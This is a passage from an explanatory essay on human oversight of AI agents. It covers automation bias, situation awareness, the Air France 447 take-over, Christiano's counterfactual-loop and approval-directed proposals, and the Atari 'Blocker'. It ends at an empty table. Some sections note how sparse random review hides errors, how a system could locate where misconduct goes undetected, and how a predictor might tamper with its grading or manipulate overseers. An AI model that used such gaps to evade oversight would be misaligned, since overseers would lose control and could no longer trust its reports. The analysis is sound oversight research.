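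Experienced radiologists also showed the bias when reading mammograms, so incentives cannot be the whole explanation. But no patient's health depended on those readings either. The size of the bias in a working clinic is still uncertain, and laboratory figures should not be applied there without adjustment.

### What the checker sees

These processes are hard for a checker to notice. Suppose, for example, that a person reviews 200 requests a day from an AI agent and that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. On about four days out of five, there will be nothing dangerous to find.

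Suppose also that the person starts out careful, with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The table compares the expected results for this person, an inattentive person and someone who approves everything. It covers 20 working days, or 4,000 requests, of which four are dangerous. The inattentive person has the 27% catch rate that Mitroff and Biggs found for the rarest items and an assumed false alarm rate of 0.5%.

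| | Careful | Slipping | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests stopped | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dangerous requests approved | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Verdicts that were correct | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The careful checker refuses about 84 requests in the month, about 80 of them unnecessarily. As the checker becomes less careful, the work gets faster, fewer colleagues complain about needless interruptions, and the share of correct verdicts rises. The only sign of trouble is two or three extra dangerous approvals, which the checker finds out about only if they cause damage that somebody traces back. The checker therefore learns from experience to be less careful, and a manager who judges checkers by their overall accuracy or speed would encourage this too.

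The example treats the catch rate as fixed within each column, but in practice it would depend on the request. Even a distracted reader might catch a blatantly dangerous command, and a careful reader would still miss some less obvious ones.

### What expertise, training and accountability can do

Expertise helps, but only partly. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the beginners did. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a much larger benefit from further training, with an odds ratio of 0.09, but this experiment included only 20 radiology residents, who judged written case descriptions instead of images. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices.

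The same review concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This seems too sweeping, because some kinds of training do help people to watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later detected more signals than people trained with rare ones, even when signals became rare for both groups. In another experiment, people who had practised a detection task several hundred times, until it became automatic, did not get worse at it over a watch. Both findings concern spotting signals and do not show that people would learn to reject a convincing wrong answer.

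First impressions of a machine may also matter, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. The radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions in a row. A trainer could instead show new users some of the machine's typical errors first, although the experiment did not test whether this would have protected the radiologists.

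Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that showing clinicians the reasons for an AI's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more. Dratsch has suggested displaying the system's confidence in each output. This might show a reader which outputs to check more carefully, but it would not help with errors the system makes with high confidence.

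Making it easier to disagree may help more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion labelled as coming from an AI if the correction took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. An approval screen that requires one click to approve but a written reason to reject would create the same obstacle.

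Accountability is the easiest remedy for organisations to write into a job description. Dratsch has said that feeling accountable for one's decisions can reduce automation bias, and research on social loafing finds that people loaf less when others can identify and evaluate each person's contribution. But feeling responsible may not be enough. In the circuit-board experiment, students in both groups said they felt responsible, had tried hard and had done a very good job, yet those working with the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed. People who believe they are already checking properly have no obvious reason to change when told they are accountable. They would need to find out what they missed, and when only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, they could wait weeks for a single example unless somebody planted test cases.

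## How supervisors lose situation awareness and take over badly

Some checkers only have to notice a bad request and refuse it. A pilot, driver or plant operator who notices a problem also has to work out what the machine was doing, find out what has gone wrong and take control, often within seconds. An alarm can alert them to the problem, but the later steps depend largely on situation awareness, which automation can weaken even in somebody who has been paying attention.

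### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, calls perception Level 1 of situation awareness, understanding Level 2 and anticipation Level 3. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, gives the example of pilots, who must know the state of their aircraft, the weather around it and how the two are related, since a thunderstorm can mean turbulence. For the user of a coding agent, Level 1 might be knowing that the agent is deleting branches, Level 2 realising that a colleague still works on one of them, and Level 3 foreseeing that the colleague will lose a day's work.

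People can have the first level without the other two. An operator may read every gauge correctly but miss that the readings together point to a leak.

Endsley's best-known way of measuring awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks the participant about the situation at that instant. An air traffic controller might have to mark where each aircraft was, name the two on course to pass too close, and say which aircraft would need an instruction next. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record. Because the questions come in the middle of events, participants cannot use what happened later to fill in what they had missed.

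Freezing also interrupts the work, and participants who expect questions may memorise values they would normally look up. An operator who cannot recall a pressure reading but knows which screen shows it will score badly, even though they might cope well in a real control room. Some researchers therefore ask questions at the end of a run or track where operators look.

### When the expert system failed

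A supervisor is out of the loop when they no longer act on a process and have lost track of it. Endsley and Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants chose routes in a car-navigation task, some alone and others with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. Depending on the group, the program recommended a route, acted only with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant vetoed its choice, or acted without the participant's input. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to choose without it.

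Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. Participants who had worked with full automation still knew the facts but understood less of what those facts meant for the route, which is a loss of Level 2 awareness. Partial automation did less harm than full automation.

If people had simply been inattentive, they should have missed the facts as well. The participants also had no other task, unlike the people in the flight simulation, who stopped checking a steady machine only when they had other work to do. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Choosing a route requires people to compare the options, which is how they come to understand the situation. When a program chooses for them, they can read the same information without working out how it fits together.

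The participants were students doing a simple task, so the size of the delay is little guide to how pilots or plant operators would perform. The researchers also varied the automation rather than awareness itself, so poor understanding may have caused the slower decisions or merely accompanied them.

### What more automation gains and costs

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a broader claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). As a machine takes over more of a task, people and machine together do better while it works properly, but people do worse when it fails. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them and another researcher published in 2014.

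The meta-analysis ranks automated systems by how much of a task they do, across four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might flag an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. For each experiment, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between −1 and 1. A positive value means the measure rose as automation increased.

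| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off was sharpest where automation began to choose actions. Six experiments compared a machine that only supplied or analysed information with one that also chose what to do. In those, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers explain this much as Endsley and Kiris do: people retain more of what they produce themselves than of what they are given, and choosing an action forces them to build a picture of the situation that they can use when the machine stops.

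The tau of −0.90 shows how consistently performance fell as automation increased, not how far it fell, because the researchers ranked conditions by whether the differences between them were statistically significant. The figure also appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, since the others have no result for manual performance after a failure. The finding on awareness is weaker still, since five of the 11 experiments found a decline, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

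One of the two was Endsley's own work with Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). More automation can give people more time to take in the situation. That benefit seems to disappear when they have other tasks to do, and freeing people for other tasks is usually the reason for automating the work.

In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots flew a simulated mission in which a computer found and identified targets. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release the weapon than when the computer did everything. They steered more accurately with either form of automation than with none. The automation in the experiment worked, so the study did not test how the pilots would cope with a failure.

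A coding agent's permission prompt is on the unfavourable side of this boundary, because the agent has already chosen the command and the user only consents or refuses. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI decision aids often automate decisions their designers meant only to support, and that the person deciding may become a passive supervisor. Slides published by the US National Academies recommend using automation to support diagnosis rather than to make decisions. They say this makes failures less harmful but warn that it also gives up some of automation's benefits.

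### The dispute over nuclear operators

Most of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the same predictions with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. While a crew tested the pressure-relief system, one valve stuck open. Later the reactor shut down automatically, and the crew had to close a second valve quickly to stop the plant losing coolant.

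The crews' measured awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. Their workload did not fall, and they handled the fault no worse.

This was one of several studies in which the pattern did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe an earlier experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, most of its participants were engineers, not licensed operators. In another study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers flagged 17 cases in which operators had probably fallen out of the loop, but did not find the decline in performance they had expected.

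Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve was part of the plant, and the computerised procedures kept working and may well have helped the crews find the fault. In a proper test, they argue, the procedures themselves would have suggested a wrong step or suddenly become unavailable. Other defenders of the lumberjack effect do not accept this objection, because real automation often goes wrong through a fault in the equipment it depends on. Skraaning (2024) has since proposed experiments on such cases, including automation that hides a plant fault from the operators.

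The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each run, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. By the end of a run, the crew may also have worked out what had confused them earlier. The experimenters answer that the fault affected the whole run, that experienced operators keep track of such things as they work, and that freezing the simulation would have disrupted realistic work. These are good reasons for waiting until the end, but they do not show that importance ratings measure what operators knew about the plant's state.

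Eight crews are also a small sample for showing that automation has no effect on performance, so the experimenters added data from two more scenarios. This larger analysis again found no effect on response time or task performance. They put its statistical power at 94%, so it would very probably have detected an effect of the size they assumed, but it could have missed a smaller one. Because the experiment did not measure routine performance, it could not test whether automation improves it, which is the gain side of the trade-off.

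The operators said they had more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserve more weight because they bear directly on the question. The experimenters suspect the operators were reacting to unfamiliar software, which is possible, but it would be odd to dismiss the ratings entirely.

Researchers disagree partly about what the lumberjack effect predicts. If it applies to all automation, the nuclear results are strong evidence against it. Its defenders describe it as a tendency that depends on training, how clearly the displays show what the machine is doing, and whether people have other work. That version is consistent with the nuclear experiments, but it is less useful to designers, who would need to know how strong each influence is to predict the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such predictions are possible for complex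 plants, which they think differ in kind from simple laboratory systems. On the present evidence, designers have good reason to worry about the trade-off when a machine chooses actions for someone busy with another task, but much less reason to assume it for a trained crew following a procedure on a well-designed display.

### What a hand-back demands

A hand-back is when a stand-in returns control or a decision to a person. Slides from NASA attribute poor responses to operators not noticing that something is wrong, not understanding what is wrong, or having lost the skill to deal with it. Between noticing a problem and understanding it, the person also has to turn away from other work and catch up with the current state of the system.

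A problem is hardest to notice when automation masks it. The NASA slides mention a China Airlines flight whose crew failed to monitor engine thrust. In that 1985 incident, one of a Boeing 747's engines lost power, and the autopilot kept the aircraft flying almost normally by correcting for the uneven thrust until it no longer could. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control.

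The delay can be much longer at sea. *On Your Watch*, an article on automation in ships, examines the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship had lost its satellite position signal, and its navigation system went on estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. The officers followed this estimate for more than a day before the ship ran aground. The article argues that automation delays both the consequences of an error and the opportunities to detect it.

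Researchers have timed take-overs most thoroughly in driving simulators, where the car usually signals that the driver must take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average, during which a car at motorway speed covers about 80 metres. Average times in individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a take-over in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when they had been holding a phone or another device.

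These take-over times mostly end when the driver starts to steer or brake, which can happen before the driver understands what is on the road. A fast take-over may therefore be a bad one, and urgency may speed up the driver's reaction more than their understanding. Participants also know they are in an experiment on automated driving, so they probably expect to have to take over.

Drivers who must supervise continuously should be better prepared to take over than drivers who are allowed to do something else, but it is less clear whether they are in practice. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier literature as mixed, with some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

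A user taking over from a coding agent rarely has to act within seconds, because the agent can usually wait. But the user still has to catch up on what the agent has done. If the agent stops after forty steps and asks whether to overwrite a database, the user has to work out which of those steps led to the question. A user who answers quickly may have skipped this work.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in 2012.

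The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were in charge. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic throttle switched off. The aircraft also lost the protection that normally prevents an Airbus from stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

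| Time after the autopilot switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| First seconds | One co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, some 3,000 above its cruising altitude |
| About 1½ minutes | The captain returned, and the stall warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled |
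| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings ended |

The co-pilots noticed the hand-back at once, and one of them soon said that they had lost the speed readings, so they had much of what they needed at Level 1. But neither began the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and neither mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. According to the BEA, the crew never identified the stall. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, but by then the crew had a different and much worse problem.

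The co-pilot's first movement of the controls is the clearest sign of missing skill. Holding a steady angle and steady power would have kept the aircraft safe, but he pulled it into a steep climb in thin air, where an aircraft responds differently than it does near the ground. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand or in the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. "Skill fade" is therefore a doubtful description, since they may never have learned these skills. Bainbridge had worried about operators who never learn a skill as well as those who fall out of practice.

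Lost awareness and lack of skill are hard to separate after that, because the recorders captured the co-pilot's control movements and words but not his reasons. He kept pulling the nose up for most of the descent. He may have misunderstood what the aircraft was doing, or recognised some of the danger and responded badly.

The cockpit also gave the crew misleading information. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its readings of the wings' angle as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the co-pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. The BEA also thought the flight director's cues might have encouraged him to pull up. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argues from aviation cases like these that interfaces often fail to tell crews what the automation is doing. On that view,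 retraining pilots would solve only part of the problem.

The accident shows that a crew can notice a hand-back immediately and still lose an aircraft that was under control moments before. It also shows a problem with relying on a person as a backup. The autopilot disconnected because it had lost reliable airspeed readings, and the pilots had to take over without them. A stand-in that hands back whatever it cannot handle will tend to do so when the human also has poor information.

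We cannot tell from one accident how often this happens or how much automation contributed to it. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and kept control. No comparable crew was flying by hand that night when its probes froze, so we cannot tell whether such pilots would have understood the fault sooner. The simulator study of Boeing 747 pilots provides a partial check. Nearly all of them also flew too slowly after a false airspeed reading, so poor control after such a fault is not unique to the Air France crew. Unlike that crew, however, the 747 pilots usually worked out what was wrong.

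Collecting more accidents can help, but it can't establish how often take-overs fail, because it leaves out the flights on which a crew took over and landed safely. In 2019, Gawron documented 26 accidents and incidents involving aircraft automation. In a later classification, 58% involved people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness, 27% involved confusion about what the automation was doing, and 36% involved difficulty in directing it, with some cases counted in more than one category.

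## Predicting the verdict of an overseer who is not consulted

The Air France co-pilots had to take over within seconds, without the airspeed readings that the autopilot had just lost. When a person only has to approve or refuse a decision, a designer can avoid such a handover by having the machine predict the person's verdict and act on it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed this in the 2010s in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on the website Arbital. He starts from three familiar arrangements, in which a system runs unsupervised, does what a person tells it, or runs while a person watches and can override it. Under his alternative, the system does what it predicts a person would have told it to do and very occasionally asks the person.

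### The procedure

For each decision that calls for human feedback, the system goes through four steps.

1. It flips a biased coin. In Christiano's example the coin comes up heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 decisions.
2. On heads, it sends the overseer the relevant context and asks for a verdict, which may arrive long after the decision.
3. On heads or tails, it predicts what the overseer would eventually say if the coin had come up heads.
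4. It acts on that prediction as if the overseer had really said it.

The overseer therefore never stops an action directly. Even when the coin lands heads, the system acts on its prediction, and the overseer's answer can improve only later predictions.

The coin replaces a hypothetical question with one whose answer can be checked, namely what this person will say if the coin lands heads. The system must not be able to predict the flip. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains that if training examples are drawn unpredictably from all of the system's decisions after it has made them, the sampled decisions cannot differ noticeably from the rest. A system that behaves well on the sample must then behave well in general.

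Christiano gives two reasons for consulting a real person. First, the system needs examples of the overseer's verdicts. A sophisticated system may need few, just as anyone who has heard a person say "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess what that person thinks of dropping them. A weaker system may have to ask regularly, but many similar systems can share the answers. Second, the overseer needs practice, because someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten how to do the job. Christiano considers this a very weak requirement, since one person can oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines and carefully review a few decisions each day or month.

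### A hundred consultations a year

Suppose a company's AI agents make 10 million such decisions a year, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. With Christiano's coin, the overseer reviews about 100 decisions a year, or two a week. The agents face about 1,000 dangerous decisions a year, and each has one chance in 100,000 of reaching the overseer, so on average the overseer sees a dangerous decision once a century.

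Two reviews a week might keep an overseer familiar with the agents' ordinary work, but they give almost no practice in recognising dangerous decisions. If one came up, the overseer might well miss it, as people often miss very rare items in visual searches.

The system would learn just as little about refusals. A predictor that always forecast approval would agree with a perfect overseer on 99.99% of decisions, and the reviews would expose it about once a century. Christiano's guarantee covers average behaviour, and 100 reviews a year are too few to reveal much about rare errors. Even if 3% of all predictions were wrong, the reviews would find no errors in about one year in 20. A year without a detected error is therefore compatible with 300,000 wrong predictions, enough to include all 1,000 dangerous decisions. The overseer would have to review 10,000 decisions a year to see one dangerous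 decision on average.

Christiano could reply that 0.001% is only an example, and that a good predictor does not need a separate refusal to learn about each danger. Today's language models already have much of the general knowledge he had in mind. But a model with that knowledge can still misjudge what a particular overseer wants, as auto mode's mistakes about authorisation show. A hundred reviews a year would rarely correct such mistakes.

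### Choosing which decisions to review

The overseer could see more of the dangerous decisions without doing more reviews if the system chose the cases. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, which funded his work on the proposal, Christiano similarly recommended asking for feedback on the decisions where it would most reduce the researchers' uncertainty (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*). For example, if a phone interrupted its owner's call with a calendar alert and had never done anything similar, it would send that decision to an evaluator, who would ask the owner how the interruption had felt.

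Suppose a filter flags the riskiest-looking 1% of the 10 million decisions, and these include 900 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. The company uses 90 of its 100 reviews on flagged decisions and 10 on the rest.

| | Equal chance for every decision | 90 reviews for flagged decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a year | 100 | 100 |
| Overseer sees a dangerous decision that the filter flagged | Once in about 110 years | Once in about 15 months |
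| Overseer sees a dangerous decision that the filter missed | Once in about 1,000 years | Once in about 10,000 years |

The gain is large, but it depends on a filter that can already detect most of the dangerous decisions, which was much of the overseer's job. The 100 dangerous decisions that the filter misses become even less likely to reach a person. If the filter and the predictor are the same model, or learned from the same data, the decisions that the filter misses may also be the ones on which the predictor wrongly forecasts approval. Selecting by uncertainty has a similar weakness, because a system that is wrong but confident will not refer the decision to a person.

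Unequal sampling also weakens the guarantee, because the reviewed decisions no longer resemble the rest. An analyst can correct for this by counting each review from the flagged group as about 1,100 decisions and each review from the other group as 990,000. The estimate is then right on average, but a single surprise in the second group would change it drastically. A system that could infer which kinds of decision people review could also infer where misconduct was least likely to be discovered. Christiano expects less demanding methods than strict random sampling to be good enough in most cases, but a company that uses them should still keep some reviews for decisions that look harmless.

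### A hurried verdict or a considered one

The proposal saves labour, and Christiano thinks it could also produce better verdicts than a person who reviews everything. Spending ten seconds on each of the 10 million decisions would take nearly 28,000 hours a year, the work of about 15 full-time employees, while spending three hours on each of 100 decisions takes 300 hours. The few people the system consults therefore have time to investigate, and the system predicts what such an investigation would conclude about all the other decisions.

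A developer facing a stream of permission prompts might approve a command to delete old branches in a second or two. Given an afternoon to decide, the same developer might check who had used each branch recently and refuse. A system trained on the quick approvals would learn to approve. It should predict the developer's considered decision instead, but ordinary use of the product produces few records of such decisions.

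Christiano proposes a test in which researchers record the circumstances of a decision, have people deliberate on it at length, and compare how well an AI and a human on the spot predicted their conclusion. If the AI did better, he argues, the objection to automating the decision would be much weaker. He would even accept a system that passed as an answer to the most common human rights concerns about autonomous weapons, though he worries more that such weapons could make killing cheaper and less risky.

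Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues made an early attempt at part of this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They asked volunteers for the probability that a statement was true. Some statements compared quantities, such as the weight of a blue whale with 50,000 kilograms, and others were claims by politicians or journalists. Volunteers answered the quantity questions within 15 seconds and could revise their answer after another minute and again after three more. For the political claims, they had longer and could search the web. The researchers then used algorithms to try to predict the final answers from a mixture of quick and slow ones.

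The algorithms had modest success. Always guessing 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.138 on the quantity questions, and the best algorithm reduced this to 0.098. When the researchers withheld about 97% of the slow answers from the training data, the best result was 0.112. On the political claims, guessing 50% gave 0.137, and the best results were 0.123 with all the training data and 0.127 with most of the slow answers withheld. Evans and colleagues warn that their data were a poor test, because extra time changed people's answers less than hoped and the researchers could not reliably separate differences between people from noise. The best algorithm on the quantity questions ignored who was answering, so it predicted a typical volunteer's answer rather than a particular person's.

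Predicting a verdict can be very different from finding the right answer. In one comparison, a program that had the correct answers and predicted that every volunteer would state them with certainty did worse than always guessing 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. A good imitator would have to reproduce those errors unless its examples came from people who had taken long enough to correct them.

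The 2018 algorithms made little use of the questions' wording, which language models can now read easily. But several papers from 2026 suggest that a model may be able to predict what a person thinks now without being able to predict how they would revise it. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared the effect of balanced arguments on people and on models playing supporters of American political parties. People became less hostile to the opposing party, whereas GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, became more hostile. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used pairs of replies from an online debating forum, one of which had changed the original poster's mind. Eight models judged each reply while playing the poster, and their judgments agreed only slightly with what had happened. The models became more resistant to persuasion when asked to judge as outside observers, so the wording of the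 request alone can shift a predicted verdict.

These experiments concern political and personal opinions, and role-play by general-purpose models may be a poor guide to a system trained on one overseer's considered verdicts. They do show that a model that predicts first reactions well still needs separate testing on whether it can predict changes of mind.

The same caution applies to groups. Christiano suggests that a whole democracy could in principle take the overseer's place, because the answer can arrive so late. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated participants with a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which citizens answered surveys before and after discussing an issue. It found that a simulation can look like a deliberation even when it doesn't match the population's views or its participants don't influence one another as they should. *The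 Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that simulated deliberation differs in kind from real deliberation, because language models lack the variety of perspectives that makes group discussion valuable. This objection applies less to predicting one developer's view of one command.

### Are there only two causes of failure?

Christiano claims that if the predictor is strong, every failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that would also have happened with human oversight. This is nearly true by definition if "human oversight" means only answering the system's request for a verdict, because the prediction either matches the answer the overseer would have given or it doesn't. But overseers also act without being asked.

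An overseer might want to ask a question before deciding, such as who else uses the branches. The verdict then depends on the answer, so the system has to predict the answer too. It may model the overseer's standards perfectly and still fail because it lacks a fact about the project. Under Christiano's scheme, this is a prediction error, but a better model of the overseer would not fix it. The system would have to look the fact up or ask someone. A designer could allow "find out first" as a predicted verdict, but the system would then lose some of the speed that made prediction attractive.

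The overseer might also have noticed something outside the supplied context. If a warehouse machine began to overheat and no sensor recorded it, a supervisor on the floor would smell burning and stop the machine. An overseer who received only the machine's log would approve its next movement, and a perfect predictor would forecast that approval. Christiano's scheme would class this as a failure that would also have occurred with human oversight, but that is true only if the human is reading the log rather than standing on the floor. Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers refused 45% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt and 76% when they saw the assembled evidence, so an accurate prediction of the first group's decisions would reproduce its misses.

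Overseers also change their minds. Someone who reads every request might approve two deletions and refuse the third after noticing that the agent keeps going to the shared server. Christiano points out that predicted verdicts can change with the environment if the predictor knows what has changed and how the person would respond. That works for a new company rule but less well for lessons the overseer would have learned on the job, because an overseer who sees one decision in 100,000 never gets that experience. The system could predict this overseer's answers correctly and still miss what a regular reviewer would have learned.

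The division into two causes also doesn't show how often either occurs. Christiano's own grant summary, which Kumar reproduces, lists harm from wrongly predicting the operator as a problem the research has to solve. He claims only that weak predictors will not fail because of a difference between their preferences and the overseer's, and he allows that they may make errors a person would have caught.

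### From verdicts to choices

Christiano extends the idea from checking proposed actions to choosing them. In *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano distinguishes this from imitation learning, in which a system takes the action the user would tell it to take. The counterfactual loop is closer to imitation, but both methods depend on predicting the responses of a person who is rarely consulted.

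Hugh's ratings have to allow for Arthur's uncertainty. Christiano imagines a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for waiting, so he crosses. Christiano's remedy is to penalise a disaster heavily and excessive caution only slightly. If Hugh rated waiting at a safe bridge 0.999, for example, Arthur would expect a higher rating for waiting than for crossing. An approval program has the same problem if it simply follows the most likely verdict, because it will approve a request that the overseer would probably allow, however bad the less likely outcome.

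Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the limits of Hugh's understanding limit Arthur too. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) raises this objection, drawing on a 2018 discussion by the researcher Abram Demski. If an AI is inventing a new technology, its plans may involve concepts the overseer has never encountered, so a model of the overseer cannot evaluate them. In response, Christiano proposes giving the hypothetical Hugh more time, powerful computers and assistants, and strengthening the overseer gradually as the agent improves. The 2026 post expresses doubt that the training methods he later developed for this purpose would work well.

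Christiano worries that very long reflection could change a person's priorities, or even convince them that they live in a simulation. He prefers to predict what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, which is easier and less likely to produce strange conclusions.

The 2026 post also explains why the approach might prevent some forms of deception. An agent that seeks a person's future approval might manipulate them into giving it. An agent that consults a model of the person as they are now should reject such a plan, because the present person would object to being manipulated. This protection depends on the model's accuracy. No human could do billions of evaluations, so the agent must use a learned substitute, and the post raises the question of what happens when the substitute's ratings differ from the real person's. An agent that searches many actions for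 the highest predicted rating is more exposed to such errors than a program that judges one command at a time, since the search may find an action that the substitute overrates.

Christiano expects mistakes in this kind of system to be fairly mild. He argues that if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will behave half-heartedly and people will soon notice. That may be true of an agent with nothing else to guide it, but a coding agent already has a task, and an apathetic overseer who approves everything removes the check on how the agent does it. Christiano also recommends that Hugh sometimes require Arthur to consult him when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Unlike the reviews in the counterfactual loop, such a consultation can prevent the harm, if Arthur recognises the stakes and waits for Hugh's answer.

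### What random reviews cannot guarantee

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the proposal in machine learning terms and adds that the prediction must not influence the verdict used to train the system. If overseers saw the predicted verdict first, they might go along with it, like the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms, and a bad prediction would then count as correct.

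This condition is harder to meet when the system acts before the overseer answers. By the next day, the overseer may know that the branches are gone and nobody has complained. Christiano lists hindsight among the resources that could improve Hugh's ratings. It might well improve the verdict, but it would also let the system's action affect the answer meant to test it. A company could ask for two verdicts, one based only on what was known before the action and another given after the outcome was clear.

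Dai also notes that a system may perform badly while it adjusts to new conditions. With 100 reviews a year, the company in the earlier example would get about eight new verdicts a month, so the adjustment could be slow. Dai is also concerned that an imperfect model of a human might behave like a person with different values.

In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the grading runs on a physical system, so a capable predictor could look for ways to tamper with it. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a model to reduce its error, does not select for such tampering. He thought the worry belonged to the study of inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the objective used in training. Dai added that one model might minimise its true error and another its recorded error, and that training could not distinguish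 them because they would behave identically in every training episode where no tampering occurred. Reviewing a random sample of decisions would not reveal the difference either.

Christiano accepts that every kind of oversight fails if a system is trying to evade it and is capable enough to succeed. He considers the predictor a minor addition to the existing points of failure, which include the communication channel and the overseer's understanding. That seems fair for a system trying to escape control, but the predictor matters much more for ordinary mistakes, because it supplies the verdict on all 10 million decisions while the overseer reviews only 100.

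## Training a model to copy an overseer's decisions

A predictor that decides almost every case without the overseer has to be very reliable, especially on the rare dangerous ones. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested an early predictor of this kind on Atari games. They wanted a program to learn each game by trial and error without ever making one particular mistake, even before it knew anything about the game. A person watched it play and blocked that mistake. A second program learned to copy the person's decisions and then took over the blocking.

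### The Blocker

The researchers slowed the games down so that the person could see every frame and the move the player program was about to make. If the move would cause a catastrophe, the person blocked it, a safe move replaced it, and the program lost points. After about four and a half hours, the researchers used these decisions to train the "Blocker", an image-recognition network that estimates whether the person would have intervened. The Blocker then oversaw the program for 12 to 24 hours with the game at normal speed.

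The researchers worried more about misses than false alarms. They had the Blocker stop every move whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold, and they recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it only as far as the player needs to learn the game.

Because losing an Atari game does no real harm, the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. They picked outcomes that a last-moment move could prevent, so the overseers, who were two of the researchers, did not have to be good players.

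| Game | Catastrophe | Human work | Catastrophes with no oversight | Catastrophes with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
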